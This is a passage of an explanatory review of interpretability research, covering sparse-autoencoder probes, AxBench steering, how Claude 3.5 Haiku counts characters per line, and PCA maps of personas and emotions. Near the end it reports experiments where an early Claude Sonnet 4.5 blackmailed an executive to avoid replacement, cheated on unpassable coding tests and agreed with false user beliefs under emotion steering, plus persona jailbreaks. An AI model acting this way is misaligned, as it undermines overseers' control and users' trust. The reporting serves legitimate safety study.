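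The dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The gap was fairly small, but the team had predicted that the SAE probes would do better.

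The public SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they were trained on general text, not conversations, and lacked features that matter in chat. The team therefore continued training them on conversations with the model, but this closed only about half of the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better than adapting the old ones.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAE because the SAE had helped the team correct the data used for the dense probe. In an early version of the data, one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned to rely on them and failed on unfamiliar prompts. The team thought it would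 probably have found the problems without the SAE, given more time.

### What a reconstruction can and cannot add

An SAE's feature values z and its reconstruction x̂ both come entirely from the activation x. For any label y, such as "harmful", this implies

I(y; x̂) ≤ I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

where I(y; x) is the mutual information, the amount that knowing x reduces uncertainty about y. Any classifier that works on z can also work on x, by computing z as its first step. The reverse does not hold, because the SAE discards the reconstruction error x − x̂, and that error may contain evidence about y.

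Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training linear probes on reconstructions instead of real activations. The AUC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with those adapted to chat. The reconstructions therefore lost little information that helped the probes on familiar prompts, but more that helped them generalise to unfamiliar ones.

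A linear probe on SAE features can learn some things that a linear probe on activations cannot, because the ReLU makes the features non-linear. One commenter on the DeepMind post therefore went too far in concluding that a probe on the features can learn only a subset of what a linear probe on activations can. Suppose an activation is a single number x, and an SAE has one feature for each sign, z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x). Their sum is |x|, so a linear probe on the features can detect that x is far from zero in either direction, which no linear probe on x can do. An SAE cannot add information, but it can put information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The hope for SAE probes rests on this and on the idea that a few meaningful features are harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers.

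### Does sparse probing test the features?

Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons for the SAE's failure, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. It may do so, but the SAE may have missed some of those concepts or learned distorted versions of them. Or the SAE may have features for misleading patterns as well as relevant ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features doesn't make it more likely to use the relevant ones.

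The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at least for now, and to work on other approaches. It kept SAEs as one of its tools and said others should keep improving them, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. Besides the harmful-intent result, which alone would not have led to this decision, the team cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known flaws such as feature absorption.

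Marks, whose SHIFT method removes unwanted SAE features by hand, objected to the team's framing of its result. He expected that even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept and nothing missing, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He also argued that a linear probe used purely as a classifier is not an interpretability method, since nobody examines its direction. If such probes perform better, that is evidence against the usefulness of interpretability in general for the task, rather than against SAEs in particular.

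Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, replied that his change of mind came from the combined evidence, not from this experiment. But he thought SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to the dense probe. A substantial gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAE was poor. He thought most of the promising uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

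Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether the features are real. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave more specific reasons why an ideal SAE might fail such a test. A task may depend on many basic concepts, so 16 features would not cover it. Or the model may not represent the relevant concept at the chosen layer, while a dense probe can still detect it by combining hundreds of weakly related clues. But Nanda is also right on the narrower point that someone who needs a detector for harmful prompts has no reason to build it from these SAE features, whatever explains their failure.

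Marks considers a different experiment fair, one in which a person decides which features a probe may use based on the features' meanings. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of the tasks with shifted test data, using a language model instead of a person. The language model read descriptions of the eight top-ranked features and ordered the features by relevance, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. Keeping only the best feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but dropping features did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses the shift had caused. The descriptions also sometimes failed to show which features would work well. For the living-room task, the language model ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, yet that feature had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts.

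Another way to favour the model's own concepts would be to have the probe predict the model's later behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, from part of the prompt. The commenter who raised the loss of information suggested this. An SAE feature might track the model's own version of harmfulness, which could differ slightly from the labellers' version. A test against human labels would penalise the feature for that difference.

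### AxBench

Detection and steering can call for different directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both with the same 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so each had at least one feature meant to represent it. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses as negative examples. The detection tests also included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

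For steering, the researchers applied each method's direction while the model answered general instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. The zero rule matters because strong steering often produces text that mentions the concept constantly and ignores the instruction. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

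The table shows averages over the four sites. Detection is the AUC, and steering is on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
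| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own supervised method, trains one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights. The prompting method used a language model to judge whether the text contained the concept, for detection, and to write an instruction telling Gemma to include it, for steering.

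The SAE's poor detection score came mostly from bad descriptions. When the researchers used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best separated the two classes, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90 per cent of the gap to difference of means. The dictionary usually contained a good detector for the concept, but the published description matching that concept was attached to a different feature. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Many of these concepts were therefore detectable from vocabulary alone, and a score near 0.92 is weak evidence of how well a feature captures a meaning.

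PCA scored lowest in this table for detection and below the SAE for steering. Wu and colleagues used only the first component of the activations on texts that contained the concept. That component captures how those texts differ from each other rather than what they share. Fitting PCA to positive and negative texts together made no significant difference. This use of PCA is much weaker than PCA regression, which uses labels to combine up to 100 components. PCA still did better than guessing, which the researchers found impressive for a method given no information about which texts were negative. When they reduced the concept to about 1 per cent of texts, PCA did substantially worse, and the SAE still did poorly despite being designed for rare concepts.

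### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A constructed example with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Let

x = (s + n, n)

where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not, and n is an unrelated quantity that varies from text to text. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels n and leaves exactly s. Its direction is (1, −1), up to length. But adding the concept to a text moves the activation along (1, 0), so steering along the probe's direction also disturbs n. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering.

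PCA on the texts that contain the concept fails in a third way. In these texts s is always 1 and only n varies, so the first component lies along (1, 1) and describes the unrelated quantity instead of the concept.

Detection and steering also differ within an SAE, because detection uses a feature's encoder row and steering uses its decoder column. In AxBench, using labelled examples to choose features raised detection scores sharply but lowered the steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

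A commenter on the DeepMind post reported a similar pattern from experiments in 2023. In those experiments, linear probes classified well but were useless for steering, difference-of-means directions did well at both, and PCA was weaker at prediction but quite good for changing behaviour. PCA's steering score in AxBench does not support the finding that PCA steers well. The 2023 experiments used a different data set, and a principal component will steer well if the chosen inputs vary mainly in the property of interest.

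### Choosing SAE features that steer

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions. They replaced the descriptions with topic tags that people had given to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A post might have the tag "baseball", for example. For each feature and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the feature was active, and treated the feature as predicting a tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They then scored how well each feature matched each tag:

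F = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with the tag on which the feature predicts it, FP the number of posts without the tag on which the feature predicts it, and FN the number of posts with the tag that the feature misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With the settings that worked best, w is about 10 for a tag found on 1 per cent of posts, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours high thresholds, which require a feature to be active through much of a post and not just on a passing mention.

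They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, along with features that scored poorly on a measure of steering ability that Arad and colleagues proposed in 2025. They then kept the 50 best matches for each site from the remaining pairs. On the larger Gemma 2 model from AxBench, steering with these features came close to the published LoRA score for several of the Stack Exchange sites but remained below prompting.

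Better labels explain much of this improvement, but some of it comes from the features themselves. The selected features steered better than random ones even when Jørgensen and Hansen tested both under their old descriptions. Dropping the measure of steering ability made only a modest difference, so on these topics a feature that closely matched a tag usually also affected what the model wrote. This is more hopeful than the result in AxBench, where better detection did not lead to better steering. The sparsest SAEs steered no better than less sparse ones.

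The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which tested it on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their topics than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that their topics were easier, so LoRA might also have scored higher if they had trained it on them. Keeping only the 50 best matches also helps the SAE, because it excludes every topic for which the dictionary has no good feature. A researcher who needs a particular concept cannot drop it for that reason.

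Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend SAE steering for products. They describe it as controlled damage to the model, mainly useful as a causal check on whether a feature's label is right. Someone who only wants the model to write about baseball could use the tagged posts that identify the SAE feature to compute a difference-of-means direction instead, but asking the model to write about baseball would probably work better than steering with either one.

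## How a model counts characters in a line

Labelled examples help only once a researcher knows which quantity to label. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) didn't know this when they began *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, predicts where to start a new line in fixed-width text. They found the quantities with sparse features and then mapped them with PCA, so the study shows what each method can add to the other.

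### The task

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line length. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains.

In the study's main example, the limit is 50 characters per line and the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". The line has 42 characters, and a space plus "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to 46 characters, so the model should write it on the same line. The prompt doesn't include the limit, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines.

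The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The researchers first tried to explain this using only probes and activation patching, and made little progress. They didn't know to treat the current character count and the line width as separate variables, and some of their probes looked for a mixture of the two. They also didn't expect the model to represent the line width only on the newline tokens, and they had assumed that a count would lie along a single direction.

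After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning its predictions accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance. This seemed to support that last assumption, but a probe can do this well even if the count follows a curve. On a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, height increases steadily along the curve, so a probe that measures only height can recover the position without detecting the coil.

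### Ten features for 150 counts

The researchers made progress by using a dictionary of 10 million sparse features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features shared across several layers. They used these features to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

The graph included two features on the word "called" that seemed to track position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers averaged every feature's value at each character count. Ten features rose and fell smoothly as the line grew longer, tiling the character count in the sense used in the constructed example. Their ranges overlapped, so two were active for most counts, and were wider at higher counts.

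The graph also contained features for the width of the previous line, for the number of characters remaining, and for the planned word "aluminum". The last two fed a feature that was active only when the next word would not fit.

Gurnee and colleagues could not have identified these features just by reading the passages that activated them most. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on the rewrapped prose. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a replication on openly available models, reports similar hill-shaped responses and that automated interpretation often missed the features' role in counting.

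### One curve in six dimensions

The overlapping ranges suggested that the features might be pieces of a single continuous object. To check, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with the same character count c:

m_c = average of x over all tokens with count c

Activations were averaged separately for each character count from 1 to 150. In a PCA of these averages, six components explained 95 per cent of the variance. The averages formed a curve that resembled a helix in the first three components and twisted in a more complicated way in the next three.

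The 95 per cent describes the variation among the averages, not among the activations themselves. If each average is weighted by its number of tokens, the covariance matrix of the activations splits into two parts:

C = C_between + C_within

C_between is the covariance of the average activations for each character count. C_within is the variation among tokens with the same count, including nearly all the variation due to what the words mean. Averaging removes C_within before PCA ranks the directions, so a variable can appear in the first few components even if it accounts for little of the total variance.

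When the researchers reconstructed the activations from the ten features alone and averaged the results by count, they got nearly the original curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Ten features could represent 150 points on the curve because the position on the curve determines which two or three features are active and how strongly.

The rippled shape alone is weak evidence about how the model works. Gurnee and colleagues show that a similar pattern appears whenever many points must fit into a few dimensions while each stays close to its neighbours and far from the rest. They built an artificial circle of points with those similarities, kept only its top five components, and found the same ripples. The shape is therefore an efficient way to store a count, but showing that the model uses it requires other evidence.

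### Comparing the count with the line width

The curve made it much easier to understand how the model detects the end of a line. Certain attention heads compare the current token with earlier newline tokens. Each head applies one linear transformation to the current token's activation and another to the newline's activation, then takes the dot product of the two results. A high dot product makes the head draw more information from that newline.

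A simplified version shows why a curve is useful here. Suppose the model places a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product is

cos(2(k − i) − 10)°

which is highest when exactly five characters remain. For a width of 50, the result is 0.64 at 20 characters, 0.99 at 42 and 1 at 45. For a width of 100, it reaches 1 at 95 characters, so the same rotation works for every width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. This increases steadily along the line and has no peak near the end.

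The real curve has more than two dimensions, which lets it bend more sharply and keeps neighbouring counts further apart. When the researchers plotted the probe directions for count and width together, they saw that the head twists one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

One head isn't enough to determine the number of characters remaining, because its output is similar at 5 and at 17. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to another curve, which represents the number of characters remaining. Two principal components captured 92 per cent of the variance in that representation.

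Many attention heads compute the character count together. In the model's first layer, each important head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs forms a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last newline, using a typical token length of about four characters, then adjust for longer or shorter tokens.

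The researchers averaged activations near the end of the network for each number of characters remaining in the line and for each length of the next token. PCA showed that the two quantities lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary could separate cases where the next token fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, using three dimensions. Some of the error came from cases where Haiku predicted a different next word.

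### Causal tests

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the main components of the 150 averages from the activations at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they removed random subspaces of the same size. The test could have been misleading if other variables shared the subspace through superposition. They think this is less likely here because the count has a value on nearly every token, so it is not sparse.

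They then changed the count in the aluminum example from 42 to other values c:

x′ = x − m₄₂ + m_c

They did this at three neighbouring early layers for "called" and made a matching change, six characters lower, for the preceding word, "also". Changing the activation only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model started a new line. A similar experiment on the number of characters remaining also worked.

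Another test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of changes to code. In the aluminum example, the model originally gave a newline a probability of 0.79, and inserting "@@" without changing the line length disrupted this prediction. The researchers also tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, mostly related to code, disrupted it substantially. Sequences that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to lower the probability of predicting a new one more. This is good evidence for the account of the heads because it doesn't depend on the averages or on PCA.

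An ideal helix is a simplification of how a model represents character counts. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning a model to break lines. Training the model to arrange its counts along an ideal helix made them fit that shape better than ordinary training on the task did, with an R² of 0.34 compared with 0.19 over counts from 20 to 300. But the helix-trained model broke lines less accurately, with an average error of 7.3 characters compared with 4.6.

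### Weekdays and months in 2024

Researchers had already combined sparse features and PCA to find curved variables. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, without specifying any variable in advance. The procedure was:

1. Group SAE features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity.
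2. Reconstruct the activations from one group at a time, ignoring tokens on which none of its features is active.
3. Apply PCA to each group's reconstructions and look for shapes such as circles.

Because the sparsity penalty favours tiling, an SAE should cover a circle with many features, and neighbouring ones should point in similar directions.

In both models, the weekdays and the months each formed a circle in the right order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the group was active overall. An analyst who plotted only the first two components might have missed the circles.

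The researchers also scored the shapes automatically. A genuinely two-dimensional variable should not split into two independent quantities under any rotation of the axes, and it should not be a mixture of separate variables that are never active together. To test for a mixture, they looked for the line through the plot with the most points in a narrow band around it. This test can distinguish the two constructed cases that look the same under PCA. With three separate directions, the best line passes through two of the three points, which account for 67 per cent of the inputs. With an evenly filled circle, the best band at the researchers' setting contains only about 22 per cent. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two tests combined.

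Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by asking them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so finding a shape in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

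In Mistral, the researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The plane found by grouping SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the weekday questions. At layer 8, where both planes were fitted, the new answer scored higher than the old one by 2.01 with the SAE plane and 2.58 with the fitted plane. With the same planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, but the fitted plane had almost no effect.

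### Grouping features by when they are active

Cosine similarity is an unreliable way to tell which features belong together. In the constructed example, four features pointing right, up, left and down could cover a whole circle, but any two are either perpendicular or opposite, so cosine similarity would put each in its own group.

Bhalla and colleagues, who worked with the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore grouped features by when they were active. They recorded whether each feature i was on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) for each input, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally used to describe magnets:

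p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relationship between features i and j once all the others are taken into account. It is positive if the two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Either can indicate a shared variable, since two features that jointly span a curve will often be active together, while two that tile different stretches of it rarely will. The method therefore groups features by the absolute value of the coupling. It then applies PCA to the feature values in each group and checks whether a few components account for most of the variance.

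The researchers compared this with four other ways to group features, using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often features were active together separated the three variables most clearly, unlike cosine similarity between decoder directions. The test was small, and Engels and colleagues found real circles using cosine similarity, so it can work when an SAE has many overlapping features for one variable.

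The Ising method, applied to an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a curve the researchers had not looked for, which seemed to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was.

Looking at single features would have given a more fragmented picture. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade.

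Differences between SAEs can also be misleading. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual features matched poorly across SAE designs, although the designs gave closely matching coordinates for a given curve. The counting features were more stable, and crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. Some features still split further. Three covered roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters, but one was active for all line widths, one mainly for wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

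The grouping method only partly solves the problem. Some features respond to parts of several variables, which makes the groups less distinct. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire also doubts that regrouping an SAE's features afterwards is the most efficient approach. The company is developing designs to find curved variables directly.

### What either method would have missed

An analyst with only the sparse features could have described line breaking correctly, but in a needlessly complicated way. Every count feature would have a separate connection to every line-width feature, so the single twist would look like a large table of unrelated numbers. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". The analyst might also have mistaken the ten count features for ten separate concepts.

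An analyst with only PCA would probably have had more trouble getting started. On a broad corpus, the character count is likely to account for little of the variance, so the first components may not correspond to it. Choosing the inputs helps only if the analyst averages activations by the right quantity on the right tokens. For example, averaging activations on ordinary word tokens by line width would miss a variable that the model represents on newlines. PCA on the counts would also not have found the feature for the planned word, and the researchers relied entirely on sparse features for that part of the explanation.

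The team's failed first attempt is the best available evidence that the features were necessary. The researchers think they probably could not have reached the same understanding without them, but this is one team's judgement about its own work. Even without the features, anyone who works out what the task requires could guess that the model needs the character count, average the activations by count and see the curve. Variables such as the number of characters remaining are harder to guess, especially if the researcher doesn't know what task the model is performing.

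Researchers might also have found the curve without averaging by count. Neighbouring count features are active together and distant ones exclude each other, which is the pattern the Ising method is meant to detect. Grouping by cosine similarity might work too, because neighbouring count features point in similar directions and could link the whole family into one group. PCA on the group's reconstructions should then show a curve. None of these studies reports trying this for character counts.

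Working out what the curve represents would be a separate problem. A weekday circle is easy to identify because each point comes from a token such as "Tuesday", but almost any word can appear at the 42nd character of a line. An analyst would have to propose several quantities, such as tokens since the last newline, characters since the last newline and position in the document, and then create texts in which they vary independently. The analyst would still need to average by count to test which quantity the curve follows.

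## Mapping personas and emotions

In the line-breaking study, the hard part was finding out which quantities the model tracked. In other cases, a researcher may already have hundreds of items, such as characters a model can play or emotions it can write about, and want to know the few main ways in which the model's representations of them differ. Two 2026 studies used PCA to answer this kind of question, although both used other directions for their main experiments on behaviour.

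### One vector per role

Chatbots normally answer in the character of a helpful AI assistant, but they can also play a pirate or a therapist. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped such characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, and Qwen 3 32B, from 2025. Their procedure was:

1. With help from a language model, list 275 roles, from "editor" and "gamer" to "oracle" and "hive".
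2. Write five instructions for each role, such as "You are a programmer with encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages", and combine each with the same 240 questions. This gives 1,200 answers per role.
3. Have a language model judge whether each answer plays the role fully, plays it partly while still identifying as an AI, or does not play it at all.
4. Discard the last group, and average the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers. Full and partial answers get separate averages, each from at least ten answers.
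5. Subtract the mean of all these role vectors and apply PCA.

| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

As with the character counts, the 70 per cent describes variation among averages. The components explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations on replies from ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the replies' topics and wording.

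The first component had characters such as "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan" at one end and "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant" at the other. Lu and colleagues suspected that it measured similarity to the model's usual assistant persona. To check, they averaged the activations from answers the model gave without playing a role, and located this average on each of the top ten components. The average was 3 per cent of the way in from one end of the range of roles on the first component, but at least 27 per cent from either end on the other nine. This is good evidence for their interpretation because the usual persona was not one of the vectors used to compute the component.

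Activations from different models have different coordinates, so the researchers compared how the roles lined up along each component. The first component was very similar across the three models, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair. The second ran from collective characters such as "swarm" and "hive" to individual ones such as "teenager" in both Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles. For the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to either. Only the first component therefore seems to be common to all three models.

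### Keeping a model close to its usual persona

Lu and colleagues used a difference-of-means direction they call the Assistant Axis for their experiments on behaviour. It is the average activation for the usual persona minus the average of the fully played role vectors.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models take on other identities more readily. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but after steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

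The researchers also tested 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a harmful persona. These succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions without the persona. Steering towards the assistant end lowered the success rate.

Models also moved along the axis without a deliberate attack. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness.

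Unlike ordinary steering, activation capping changes an activation only if it has moved too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest value allowed along that axis. If τ is 5 and an activation's value along the axis is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the value to 5. If the value is 7, the minimum in the formula is zero and the activation doesn't change.

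Lu and colleagues tried many thresholds and ranges of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best setting capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their recorded answers. It cut the rate of harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used results from the same tests to choose this setting, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

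The axis also leaves out much of what makes a persona harmful. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the usual persona, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

### A map of 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, spread over 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and computed one vector per emotion:

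v_e = (I − PPᵀ)(m_e − m̄)

Here m_e is the average activation for emotion e, and m̄ is the average across all emotions. The columns of P are principal components of separate, emotionally neutral texts, enough to explain half the variance in those texts. Multiplying by I − PPᵀ removes anything along those components. PCA serves here as a filter, on the assumption that directions varying a lot in neutral text probably have little to do with emotion. The main findings also held without the filter.

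The researchers then applied PCA a second time, to the 171 emotion vectors. The first component explained 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15 per cent and separated calm, reflective emotions from intense ones. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). For the 45 words that had ratings from a human study, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

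Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because they expected a simple text-comparison model to show a similar pattern on the same stories, or even on the emotion words alone. The map is therefore a check that the vectors contain sensible information about emotions, but we can learn little from it about how Claude uses them.

### Causal tests with the emotion vectors

To test whether the representations affect behaviour, the researchers steered with individual emotion vectors instead of the components. In one scenario, the model acted as a company's email assistant and discovered that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 per cent of the typical activation length raised this to 72 per cent, while adding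 "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. Subtracting "calm" raised it to 66 per cent.

Valence cannot explain these results, because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. Arousal does not explain them well either, because subtracting "nervous", presumably a high-arousal emotion, made blackmail more common. Subtracting it also left fewer moral reservations in the model's reasoning. The first two components account for 41 per cent of the variation among the emotion vectors, so an experiment restricted to them would have lost most of what distinguishes "desperate" from "sad".

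The vectors also affected how often the model cheated. On seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the "desperate" vector was strongly subtracted and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly added. Some steered answers showed no visible sign of desperation. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher.

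Valence was a better guide to preferences. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

The two axes also summarize how training changed the model. After the model was trained to act as an assistant, it had higher values for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lower values for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a shift towards lower valence and lower arousal, which is much easier to understand than 171 separate changes.

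### Why these questions suit PCA

Both teams had already chosen what to compare and wanted a short list of the main differences. PCA finds these differences and ranks them by how much variation they explain, and a single component can represent a contrast such as pleasant versus unpleasant. Averaging over hundreds of answers or stories also kept much of the unrelated variation out of the first components, as it did for the character counts.

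A few hundred vectors are far too few to train an SAE, because it could simply give each of the 171 emotions its own feature.

An existing SAE, trained on a broad corpus, could still be applied to the same stories or answers. One member of the emotion team explored sparse features early in the project, but the experiments used averages. Sofroniew and colleagues also cite an SAE study by Wu and others, separate from AxBench, which extracted emotion features and found that valence and arousal organised them too. SAE features can lead to much the same map, and they have an advantage when the researcher has no list to start from, as in the work that found SAE features for a misaligned persona.

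### Does the list decide the axes?

PCA gives every vector equal weight, so the choice of items can change the result even if the model stays the same. Suppose four emotions lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variance is ½ along both axes, so PCA ranks neither above the other. If the researcher adds two near-synonyms for each of the last two emotions, the list has eight items, and the variance becomes ¼ horizontally and ¾ vertically. The vertical axis is now the first component only because the list has more words for it. The real list of emotions includes "afraid", "frightened", "scared", "terrified" and "panicked", which may well have increased the variance along valence.

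The role study has a less obvious version of this problem. Qwen had 463 vectors for 275 roles, so at least 188 roles must have had two vectors, one from answers that fully played the role and one from answers that still identified the speaker as an AI. The first component may partly reflect this difference, which the study's design introduced. Agreement between the three models does not rule this out, because all three used the same roles and the same split. Repeating the PCA with only the fully played roles would test this directly.

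Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles. Each trait vector was the average activation on answers that showed the trait minus the average on answers that avoided it, so this version did not have the same split. The first component ran from traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to ones such as "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter", and the correlation between models was above 0.81. This makes it less likely that the original axis came only from the list of roles, although the same language model helped write both lists. The researchers also say their roles probably miss some dimensions of persona.

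### Comparing a component with a difference of means

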